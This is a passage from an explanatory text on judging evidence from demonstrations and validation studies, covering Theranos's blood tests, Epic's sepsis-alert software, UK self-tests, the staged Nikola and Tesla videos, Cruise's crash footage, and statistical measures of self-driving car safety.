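These two values are the *limits of agreement*. If the established machine gives 4.5, the new one could give anything from 3.9, which is normal, to 5.9, which is high enough to alarm a doctor. If the company had demonstrated the new machine only on person C, the two machines would have agreed perfectly.

Some of the scatter comes from the established machine, so a careful study runs each sample twice on both machines. Cheung showed the jury a spreadsheet of such repeats, KTVU reports. The traditional machines typically gave the same result the second time, while the Edisons often gave very different ones. The Edison's vitamin D readings were sometimes up to three times as high as the traditional machines'.

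Theranos also compared finger-prick blood with blood from a vein. Among samples with normal potassium by the established method, 6.2% gave a finger-prick reading above 6, a level that doctors treat as critical. R², which measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect line), was 0.07 for bicarbonate and 0.41 for sodium. Master had once compared two established makers' sodium tests and found an R² of 0.84. A high R² would not have shown that Theranos's tests were accurate, since a machine that always read 30% too high would still score 1, but a value near zero is strong evidence that a test does not work. The bicarbonate test ran on a modified Siemens analyser, so the company's problems were not limited to the Edison.

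### The Mount Sinai study

Theranos could keep its own comparisons private, but outsiders could still buy its tests. In July 2015, researchers mostly from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York bought some. Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues published the results in 2016 in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*.

The researchers recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, and compared the results of 22 common blood tests from Theranos with those from Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American testing companies. Each person gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last samples came from a vein, and the researchers split each into six sets of tubes for Quest and LabCorp. For the second and third, the volunteers went to two shops offering Theranos's finger-prick tests. Sending several sets of tubes to each conventional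 laboratory let the researchers measure how much results from established services vary, so they could judge Theranos fairly.

| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results missing | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Results outside the laboratory's normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

At these rates, a healthy volunteer taking 22 tests could expect about 2.7 abnormal results from Theranos and 1.7 from either of the others. Each extra abnormal result could lead to another appointment and another test.

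The clearest discrepancy was in cholesterol. At a level of 200 milligrams per decilitre, Theranos's results were 9.3% lower than those of the conventional laboratories, which differed from each other by 1.9%. Federal rules allow a total error of 10%, so a bias of 9.3% leaves almost no room for random error. A doctor relying on the lower figure might not prescribe a drug that the patient needed.

Other results were less bad for Theranos. Its measurements of red blood cell counts and triglycerides, a type of fat, agreed with those from the other services. The services differed significantly on 15 of the 22 measurements, but some of those differences were between LabCorp and Quest.

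The study was independent in most important respects, since the researchers chose the tests, accounted for the missing results and published without needing Theranos's permission. One limitation was that the finger-prick and vein blood were separate samples, though for 90% of volunteers they were taken within 90 minutes of each other. Kidd and colleagues also had no duplicate tubes from the same finger prick, so they could not separate variation caused by the machine from real changes in the blood. Because the volunteers were healthy, the study provided little evidence of how well the service detects disease.

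The researchers did not know which machines Theranos had used either. None of their 22 tests is among the twelve Edison tests that Master reviewed, so the study almost certainly measured how other companies' analysers performed with Theranos's small samples. It is good evidence about the service people were buying, but it provides almost no evidence about the Edison.

### What the inspectors found

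Inspectors from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) could ask for records that customers would not see. They arrived unannounced at Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in late 2015 and found that it failed five major federal requirements. One failure, in the testing of blood cells and clotting (haematology), put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016), the agency uses this term when a laboratory's failings have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury, harm or death.

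Theranos responded that the finding applied to haematology, not the whole laboratory, as KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients* reports. That was true, but such failures were rare. According to figures in Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*, only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a deficiency in haematology.

The agency rejected Theranos's plan to correct the problems. It said that exhibits were missing and that the company had not explained how it concluded that no patients were affected. On one form, staff had recorded testing a batch of bacterial growth medium on 14 January 2016, four days before it arrived. Whoever reviewed the form in February did not note the discrepancy.

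An inspection mainly establishes whether a laboratory follows proper procedures. Holmes's lawyers pointed out on appeal that the inspectors had made no finding about whether the company's technology was accurate. But the inspection forced Theranos to review the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015. Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired as laboratory director in 2016 to respond to the agency, led the review, which concluded that every Edison result might have affected a patient. Theranos then voided all the Edison results from those years. Das testified that he told Holmes the devices had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". She blamed the way the laboratory had been run, an explanation he found unconvincing.

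### A sepsis alarm that did worse outside the company

Some medical products give a warning instead of a measurement. The first thing to check for these is their *sensitivity*, the share of sick people they detect. McGinn retells the experience of Tyler Shultz, a colleague of Cheung's who worked on an Edison test for syphilis. The device detected 65% of positive samples on the first run and 80% on the second, while the company's validation report claimed 95%.

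Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released software in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Every 15 minutes, the software uses a patient's records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Developers usually summarise such a program's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. Guessing produces an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking produces 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

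In 2021 Andrew Wong and other outside researchers published an external validation, a test on patients whose data had not been used to build the program. They found an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, meaning the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have dealt with about seven false alarms for each real case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found a similar AUC of 0.65. The same review found a much smaller gap for Epic's program for predicting readmissions, which scored 0.70 against the company's 0.73.

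One possible reason the sepsis program performed poorly is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may be accurate but too late to help. Epic also built the program using a definition of sepsis that differed from the clinical one.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt program that addressed earlier criticisms of the method and that hospitals could tune to their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time testing supported the company's claim. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. It did better than the first version at all four.

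Most of the program's alerts were still false, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The researchers set the program to catch 60% of these, or about 25. It also raised an alert for 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only 25 of its 188 alerts (13%) were correct. At the other three health systems, 20% to 26% of alerts were correct. Other companies' alerts have the same problem, and staff who see too many false ones may start to ignore them.

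The choice of patients also affects the result. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the program caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The study was also not blinded. Staff could see the alerts and might have responded by ordering antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Because these orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, a false alarm could have contributed to a patient being counted as a case. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed since the program was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

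Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying the program at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran without staff seeing its scores. Its accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range, when they used one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour.

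Both figures describe the same program and the same patients. The per-stay calculation uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. It ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis also left within five hours, so the program had little time to raise false alarms about them. Counted by hour, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when counted by stay.

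Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings that would have been correct. Their hospitals had not tuned the program to local patients. In the larger study, all four health systems had done so, and the AUC for individual predictions over the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. Neither study was designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

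Epic said 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### Tests on the pharmacy shelf

Hospitals can check a program against their own records, but someone buying a self-test in a shop has to rely on the information on the box. For *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023*, Hillier, Deeks and colleagues (2025) searched shops within ten miles of the University of Birmingham and obtained 30 tests for conditions ranging from vitamin D deficiency to HIV. They left out pregnancy tests, which are well established.

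The instructions for 24 of the tests made claims about performance. Nineteen gave a figure for accuracy, and ten of those claimed at least 98%. None gave the chance that a positive result is correct, which is probably what a worried buyer most wants to know. Suppose a test is right for 98% of people with a condition and 98% of people without it, and 1% of buyers have the condition. Out of 10,000 buyers, the test correctly identifies 98 of the 100 who have it, but it also gives a positive result to 198 of the 9,900 who don't, so about two-thirds of the positive results are wrong.

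The researchers asked manufacturers and distributors for the studies behind the claims, but obtained reports for only 12 of the 30 tests. The reports often left out basic information about the participants and seldom mentioned blinding. The instructions for 17 tests named the method used for comparison, and for five of those it was another rapid test. Agreement between two rapid tests is weak evidence, since both could make the same mistakes.

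Hillier and colleagues also judged that 18 of the 30 tests had at least one serious problem with the equipment, sampling or instructions that could make the result wrong or lead the user to misread it. All the tests needed a European safety mark before going on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body that reviews its evidence for the mark.

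## What did the Nikola, Tesla and Cruise videos leave out?

Three films that American companies showed between 2016 and 2023 gave viewers the wrong idea, even though a film of a vehicle looks easier to judge than a blood test. Anyone can see whether a truck is moving or a car has stopped at a red light. Nikola's film showed an electric truck that seemed to be driving, and Tesla's showed a car that seemed not to need its driver. Cruise's footage showed a crash involving one of its driverless taxis. Cruise chose what each audience saw, although the footage was not a demonstration in the usual sense because nobody planned the crash.

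### Nikola's truck on the hill

Trevor Milton founded Nikola in about 2015 to build trucks that ran on batteries and hydrogen. On 1 December 2016 he unveiled a prototype, the Nikola One, to customers and investors. He told them that it "fully functions and works" and that a chain on the seats would keep people from driving it off the stage.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2021 indictment of Milton, the truck had no gears or motors, and staff had towed it onto the stage at night. An external battery and a cord running to the wall powered its lights and screens, and staff worked the headlights by remote control.

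In 2017 a multinational company asked to use the truck in a commercial about innovation. The script called for it to pull up at a stop sign. The truck had no motors, so the crew towed it to the top of a hill, the driver released the brakes, and it rolled down to the sign. They did this three times. Staff had removed the batteries and the gas turbine beforehand in case of fire or explosion. They also had to tape up a door, built from minivan parts, to stop it falling off.

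Milton then had an employee edit the raw footage into a short video of the truck moving along a road that looks level. Nikola published it on 25 January 2018. TechYes reports that prosecutors also allege some of the footage was sped up, making the truck look faster than it was.

A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, President Trump pardoned him in 2025, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its civil case that September, as it announced in *Trevor R. Milton* (2025). The central fact about the film does not depend on the prosecution, because Fortune (2020) reported that Milton himself had said the Nikola One never drove under its own power.

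### Coasting to 56 miles per hour

In September 2020, Hindenburg Research's *Nikola* presented evidence that the truck had only rolled. Hindenburg was an investment firm that bet on companies' share prices falling and then published its reasons. The report's first evidence was text messages from a former employee who had spoken to Nikola's chief engineer about the filming.

That evidence was second-hand, so Hindenburg also looked for the road. It identified a straight two-mile stretch south of Grantsville, Utah, with a steady slope of 3%. An investigator parked an SUV at the top and put it in neutral. The SUV, a 2017 Honda Pilot according to Fortune, rolled for about 2.1 miles and reached 56 miles per hour.

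A 3% slope drops only three metres in every hundred, so a camera can easily make it look flat. Over two miles, however, the road drops about 97 metres. If there were no friction or air resistance, a vehicle's speed at the bottom would depend only on the height of the drop, *h*, and the acceleration due to gravity, *g*:

*v* = √(2*gh*) = √(2 × 9.8 × 97) ≈ 44 metres per second

That is nearly 100 miles per hour. Real vehicles roll more slowly because air resistance grows with speed until it and the drag of the tyres balance the pull of the slope, and the vehicle stops accelerating. A top speed of 56 miles per hour is quite believable for an SUV rolling without engine power.

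The road test showed that a vehicle could reach highway speed on that road without propulsion, so the film was not evidence of a working motor. The test did not prove that Nikola's truck had rolled. A truck is heavier than an SUV, which helps it keep rolling, but it also has to push more air aside. Hindenburg stood to make money if Nikola's shares fell, which is a good reason to check its work. Anyone with a car could do so by repeating the test.

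A visitor to the film shoot could have checked even more easily whether the Nikola truck could drive under its own power, by asking the driver to turn round and go back up the hill.

### What "in motion" meant

Four days after Hindenburg's report, Nikola replied that it "never stated its truck was driving under its own propulsion" (quoted in Mikael Thalen, *Electric truck startup faked its vehicle driving*). It had only described the truck as "in motion", which was true. Hindenburg took the reply as an admission.

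Nikola's defence is literally correct about the words "in motion", but the company had made other claims about the truck. Its Facebook post introduced "the 1,000 HP, zero emission Nikola semi-truck in motion", though the truck had no motors to produce any horsepower. At the unveiling, Milton had also assured the audience that the truck was "not a pusher", the industry's term for a show vehicle that moves only when somebody pushes it. People who remembered this had good reason to think that a Nikola truck in motion was driving under its own power.

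Many viewers thought the truck was driving under its own power. Hindenburg found industry publications that described the film as "road testing", and Nikola played it at a ceremony where Arizona's governor announced a new factory. Nikola could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a caption that the truck had no motors and was rolling downhill. It probably would not have published the film with that caption, because the film would no longer have served its purpose.

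### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto

The car in Tesla's film really could drive. Tesla released the film in October 2016, when it announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. In the film, a Tesla drives through traffic from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. The Deep Dive's *Tesla* describes a man in the driver's seat who barely touches the wheel. At the end he gets out and the car parks itself, stopping on the way for someone crossing the road.

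Tesla's video opens with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons ..."

The most detailed account of the filming comes from Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who worked on it and later became director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In July 2022 he gave a deposition, or sworn testimony outside court, in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who crashed in 2018 while using Autopilot. Claims Journal carried a Reuters report on the transcript.

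Elluswamy testified that the film did not show how a production car performed at the time. He said Tesla had made a three-dimensional map of the route beforehand. The Verge quotes him as saying the car "was using additional premapped information to drive", whereas the version on sale relied on its cameras and sensors. He also said drivers had taken control during test runs, and a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside.

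In 2021 *The New York Times* had reported much the same from unnamed employees. According to the passage that Zeus News reproduces, they said the car needed repairs after hitting a barrier. Elluswamy's account is stronger evidence because he gave it under oath and, as a Tesla employee, had little reason to make the company look worse.

Outsiders could also have learned from Tesla's filings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies testing self-driving cars in the state had to report how often their drivers took over. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, notes that Tesla reported only 550 miles of automated driving for all of 2016, 530 of them in October, in the run-up to the film. Drivers took over about once every 2.94 miles.

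At that rate, if takeovers came at random, a ten-mile drive would have a chance of *e*^(−10/2.94), or about 3%, of needing none. But 530 miles is enough for 53 attempts, which would give the team an 83% chance of at least one clean drive. The real takeovers probably clustered at difficult places, which engineers could then work on, and the form did not identify the miles that Tesla drove for the film. Even so, Tesla could plausibly have filmed a drive without takeovers using a car that needed one about every three miles.

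### What Tesla edited and what it left unsaid

The film lasts three minutes and 45 seconds. According to The Autopian, Tesla sped up some sections to fit in the whole trip, and the picture cuts between cameras. Viewers could see this editing, and probably few thought the car was really moving that fast.

The larger omissions would have remained even if Tesla had released the same drive uncut and at normal speed. Viewers would still not have known about the map, the takeovers on earlier runs or the fence, or that no customer could buy a car that drove like this one.

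The caption may have been accurate about the drive on screen. The reports of Elluswamy's testimony don't indicate that the man in the seat steered or braked during the published take. A prototype that drives itself along a route its makers have mapped is a real achievement, and a film of it is curated. But the film was closer to staged for viewers who thought the car on screen was the car on sale. Tesla made that mistake easy by releasing the film alongside an announcement about the cars it was selling.

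Elluswamy said the intent was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to show "what was possible to build into the system". This is a common and respectable reason to make a demonstration, but Tesla did not tell the audience that this was its purpose.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, knew that the car could not yet do everything the drive showed. Bloomberg obtained emails he sent to the Autopilot team about the drive. In one, quoted by Carscoops, he wrote, "Since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it." Hardcoding means writing fixed instructions for a particular case, such as one junction, instead of software that can handle any junction. Musk said Tesla would later replace these parts with proper code, and that he would tell the world the drive showed what the car "will" be able to do, not what it could do on delivery.

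Yet Musk also dictated the opening text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023), and Stumpf notes that it is in the present tense. When Musk shared the video, he wrote that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)". The emails are some evidence that he did not plan to deceive anyone about what buyers would receive on delivery, but they also show that he had a more accurate description and left it out of the caption.

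Tesla could have fixed the omission with one line: "Prototype software, on a route we mapped in advance, not yet available to customers." Or it could have let a journalist choose the destination on the day. In 2023, more than six years after the film, Tesla still stated on its website that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

### Cruise's footage of a crash

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

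Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

The report criticizes Cruise, but it is not independent evidence, because people working for the companies involved wrote it without interviewing the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The report is most useful for the messages it reproduces, since staff wrote many of them before anyone accused Cruise of hiding anything.

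Within two weeks of the crash, Cruise had at least six versions of the footage.

| Version | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The Nissan hitting the woman | Probably nobody outside Cruise |
| 12 seconds | The same, and the woman landing in front of the Cruise car | Probably nobody outside Cruise |
| 14 seconds | Events up to about the moment the Cruise car hit her | Police |
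| 21 seconds | The 14-second version, slowed down | Reporters |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras | The crash and the dragging | City officials; how much regulators saw is disputed |
| About nine minutes, six cameras | The minute before the crash until the rescue | The DMV, on 13 October |

Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's managers badly wanted to correct them. Shortly after midnight, press staff drafted a statement for reporters, which they believed to be true, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At 3.45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. By 7.30 a.m. the company's leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to change what they were telling the press.

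Press staff kept giving reporters the same line and the 21-second clip into the afternoon, by which time the line was no longer an honest mistake but a false statement. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that repeated the line. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician described it, but Cruise did not delete the line from its press notes until a week later.

### Showing the film to officials

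Cruise planned instead to show officials the 45-second version, let the video "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Wood played or tried to play it at four online meetings on 3 October.

The first meeting was with an adviser to the mayor, and the second was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Wood was connecting from home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two colleagues recalled that at one point he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The officials thanked the company, and the notes record the remark "Video worth 1000 words."

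Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the meeting, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the footage. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports, although NHTSA's instructions asked for details of what happened after the crash. A month later, under pressure from GM, it included the dragging in its third report.

The third meeting, with the DMV, is the most disputed. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, it said the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who could remember said Wood had played the full film, though one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer showed that he had the full film and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but it did not show which version he had played.

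When Cruise showed the DMV the nine-minute version at a later meeting on 13 October, an official objected that it was not the film they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. This suggests that Wood had played a nine-camera film on 3 October, but not that the officials saw the end of it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full film and that the connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. That would mean both sides could be sincere, but the law firm reached this conclusion after hearing only Cruise's side.

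The lawyers also found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But showing a video without explaining it only works if the audience can see it. When the picture froze, Cruise's employees "remained silent", in the lawyers' words, quoted by Gizmodo. Some employees later described, partly second-hand, a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. At the very least, people who knew about the most serious part of the crash let officials leave without telling them about it.

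The CPUC did not see the video that day. Jose Alvarado of Cruise phoned Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the CPUC, and says he offered to show it to her. Kong swore in a declaration that he made no such offer. A comment that one of Alvarado's colleagues wrote on 10 October, before the dispute began, supports his account. Neither Alvarado nor Kong claims that he mentioned the dragging. The CPUC received the video on 19 October.

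The last meeting on 3 October was with San Francisco's transport, fire and police departments, and this time the film played smoothly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Wood replayed the film up to half a dozen times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two Cruise employees were seeing the film for the first time. One said the second movement was "very obvious", and the other compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning".

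Officials who had a clear picture of the same film, shown by the same presenter on the same day, noticed the dragging for themselves. This suggests that the film did show the dragging and that a bad connection was enough to obscure it, although the audiences were different people and some DMV officials reportedly looked away in distress. Cruise could have avoided the problem by saying aloud that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet after stopping.

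### What an uncut film can show

Some videos of self-driving cars are unedited, such as one that the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2020 of its car driving through Jerusalem. Passengers also post their own rides, including some that a company would probably not choose for its publicity. In 2021 Joel Johnson, who often filmed his rides in Waymo robotaxis in Arizona, posted one in which the car stopped at some traffic cones, blocked the road, and drove off when a Waymo worker arrived to help.

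An uncut film rules out some tricks, such as joining the good parts of several attempts into one, and lets viewers see every hesitation and how long it lasted. In the Cruise case, a few more seconds of footage would have shown reporters the part of the crash they missed.

Uncut footage would have helped much less with the other two films. Nikola's truck rolling down the whole slope would have looked like two miles of steady driving. The footage would have exposed the trick only if it had included the tow truck, and the people filming choose when to start. Tesla's drive would have looked slower and less exciting, but viewers still would not have seen the map.

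The nine-minute film that Cruise showed the DMV was by far the longest version, and it included the car's second movement. But it omitted footage from the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the dragging, and showed only the woman's legs from one side. One official said it felt as though Cruise had skipped something.

Viewers also can't tell from a film whether anyone is helping the car remotely, whether customers have the same software, or how many other drives the company recorded but did not publish. Selection is less of a problem with Johnson's films because Waymo did not choose which ones to publish, though a passenger may also prefer to post the interesting rides.

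Even a complete film of the only drive a company recorded would be weak evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, ten miles without a takeover are compatible with an average of one takeover every 3.3 miles, barely better than the rate Tesla reported for 2016. Supporting a rate below one per thousand miles would require about 3,000 miles without a takeover, or 100 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour.

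## What evidence would show that a car drives itself safely?

A video of a car driving itself well for a few miles is almost no evidence about how likely it is to kill someone, because even bad human drivers rarely kill anyone. American drivers cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars could have twice that death rate and still drive for years without killing anyone.

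### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They began with the most favourable case, in which nobody dies during the test. The formula behind the rule of three then gives *n*, the number of miles that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

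(1 − 0.0000000109)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take enough driving to record about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

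The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a discussion among safety engineers (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strictly, the count of miles should restart with every software update. Companies pool the miles from different versions because they would otherwise never have enough, but a large total could then hide a recent update that made the car less safe.

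A company can measure safety much sooner from milder crashes because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock give rates for human drivers of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet could show that it beats those rates with 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Real fleets do crash, so they need more miles than that, but a large company can drive tens of millions. But a car could be excellent at avoiding milder crashes and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

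Tests on a track can expose a bad system before it carries passengers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving program, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's test track. The program had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Testers can reject a car this unsafe without the 275 million miles of driving they would need to show that a good car is safe.

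### Counting takeovers

Before a company removes the driver, the most obvious measure is how often the driver has to take over. California required companies testing on its roads to report these takeovers, which is how outsiders learned that Tesla's drivers took over about every three miles in 2016. The rules covered takeovers that followed a technical failure or were needed for safety, and companies had to decide which takeovers qualified.

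Suppose two companies each test their cars for 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 100 times. One company reports every takeover, a rate of one per 100 miles. The other reconstructs each event on a computer, concludes that the car would have coped in 90 cases, and reports only the other 10, a rate of one per 1,000 miles. Both may be following the rules honestly. A company can also improve its rate by testing on quieter roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, though waiting longer might make the testing more dangerous.

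California's mileage figures are useful only with crash counts from the same fleet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents by 23.4 million test miles in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, slightly below a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. As the paper warns, the incidents include near misses and events outside California, so the two rates can't be fairly compared.

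### What the federal crash reports count

Since 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes if automation was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, but it does not require them to report mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 injury or damage incidents for self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. It estimates that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles.

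Even that decline is uncertain. The 2025 mileage depends on guesses about Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, for which the paper had estimates of 49% and 68%. In June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many very minor incidents, which would have reduced the count even if the cars had not improved.

Crash counts depend on how a crash is defined. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the federal record lists this as a crash with a fixed object. A human driver who hit the same pothole would probably not have called the police, so the incident would be missing from crash counts based on police reports.

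*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes several other ways to misread the data. Counting only reports that list no operator as "driverless" crashes yields 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company for 2021 to 2024, because Cruise listed its cars as having a remote operator. Towing is also a poor measure of severity. Tow trucks took only the self-driving vehicle in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. That seems to reflect how fleets recover their cars, since the self-driving vehicle was usually standing still when the other hit it.

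The companies write the descriptions of their own crashes and can ask NHTSA to redact them as confidential. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and compared its answers with the coded part of the reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the description in only seven. In at least 20 of 112 crashes that set off an airbag, the description did not mention the airbag going off.

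### Insurance claims

Insurers' records avoid some of these problems because a claim begins when somebody outside the company asks for money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

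The comparison also included people driving recent models with modern safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group, which implies that the group had about 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. A company that compares new cars with all cars on the road therefore has an advantage regardless of its software.

Waymo helped write that study with the insurer Swiss Re. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which the car's owner isn't responsible, and can take a long time to settle. In July 2026 NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, said its members still lacked credible data on how often automated cars cause losses and what those losses cost, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

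### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, publishes much more than its competitors. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered an update in which Waymo reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, driven in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

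That is very close to 275 million, but Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with the human rate. Its comparison covers less severe outcomes, and the counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
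| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on only three crashes. If crashes happen at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 at 95% confidence. Compared with the human figure of 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The same calculation for the 183 injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance and treat the human figures as exact.

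The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure for those crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

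Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving in the centre, so their overall rate is 2.9. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the right comparison is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. The weighting is sensible, but the result then depends on good local data.

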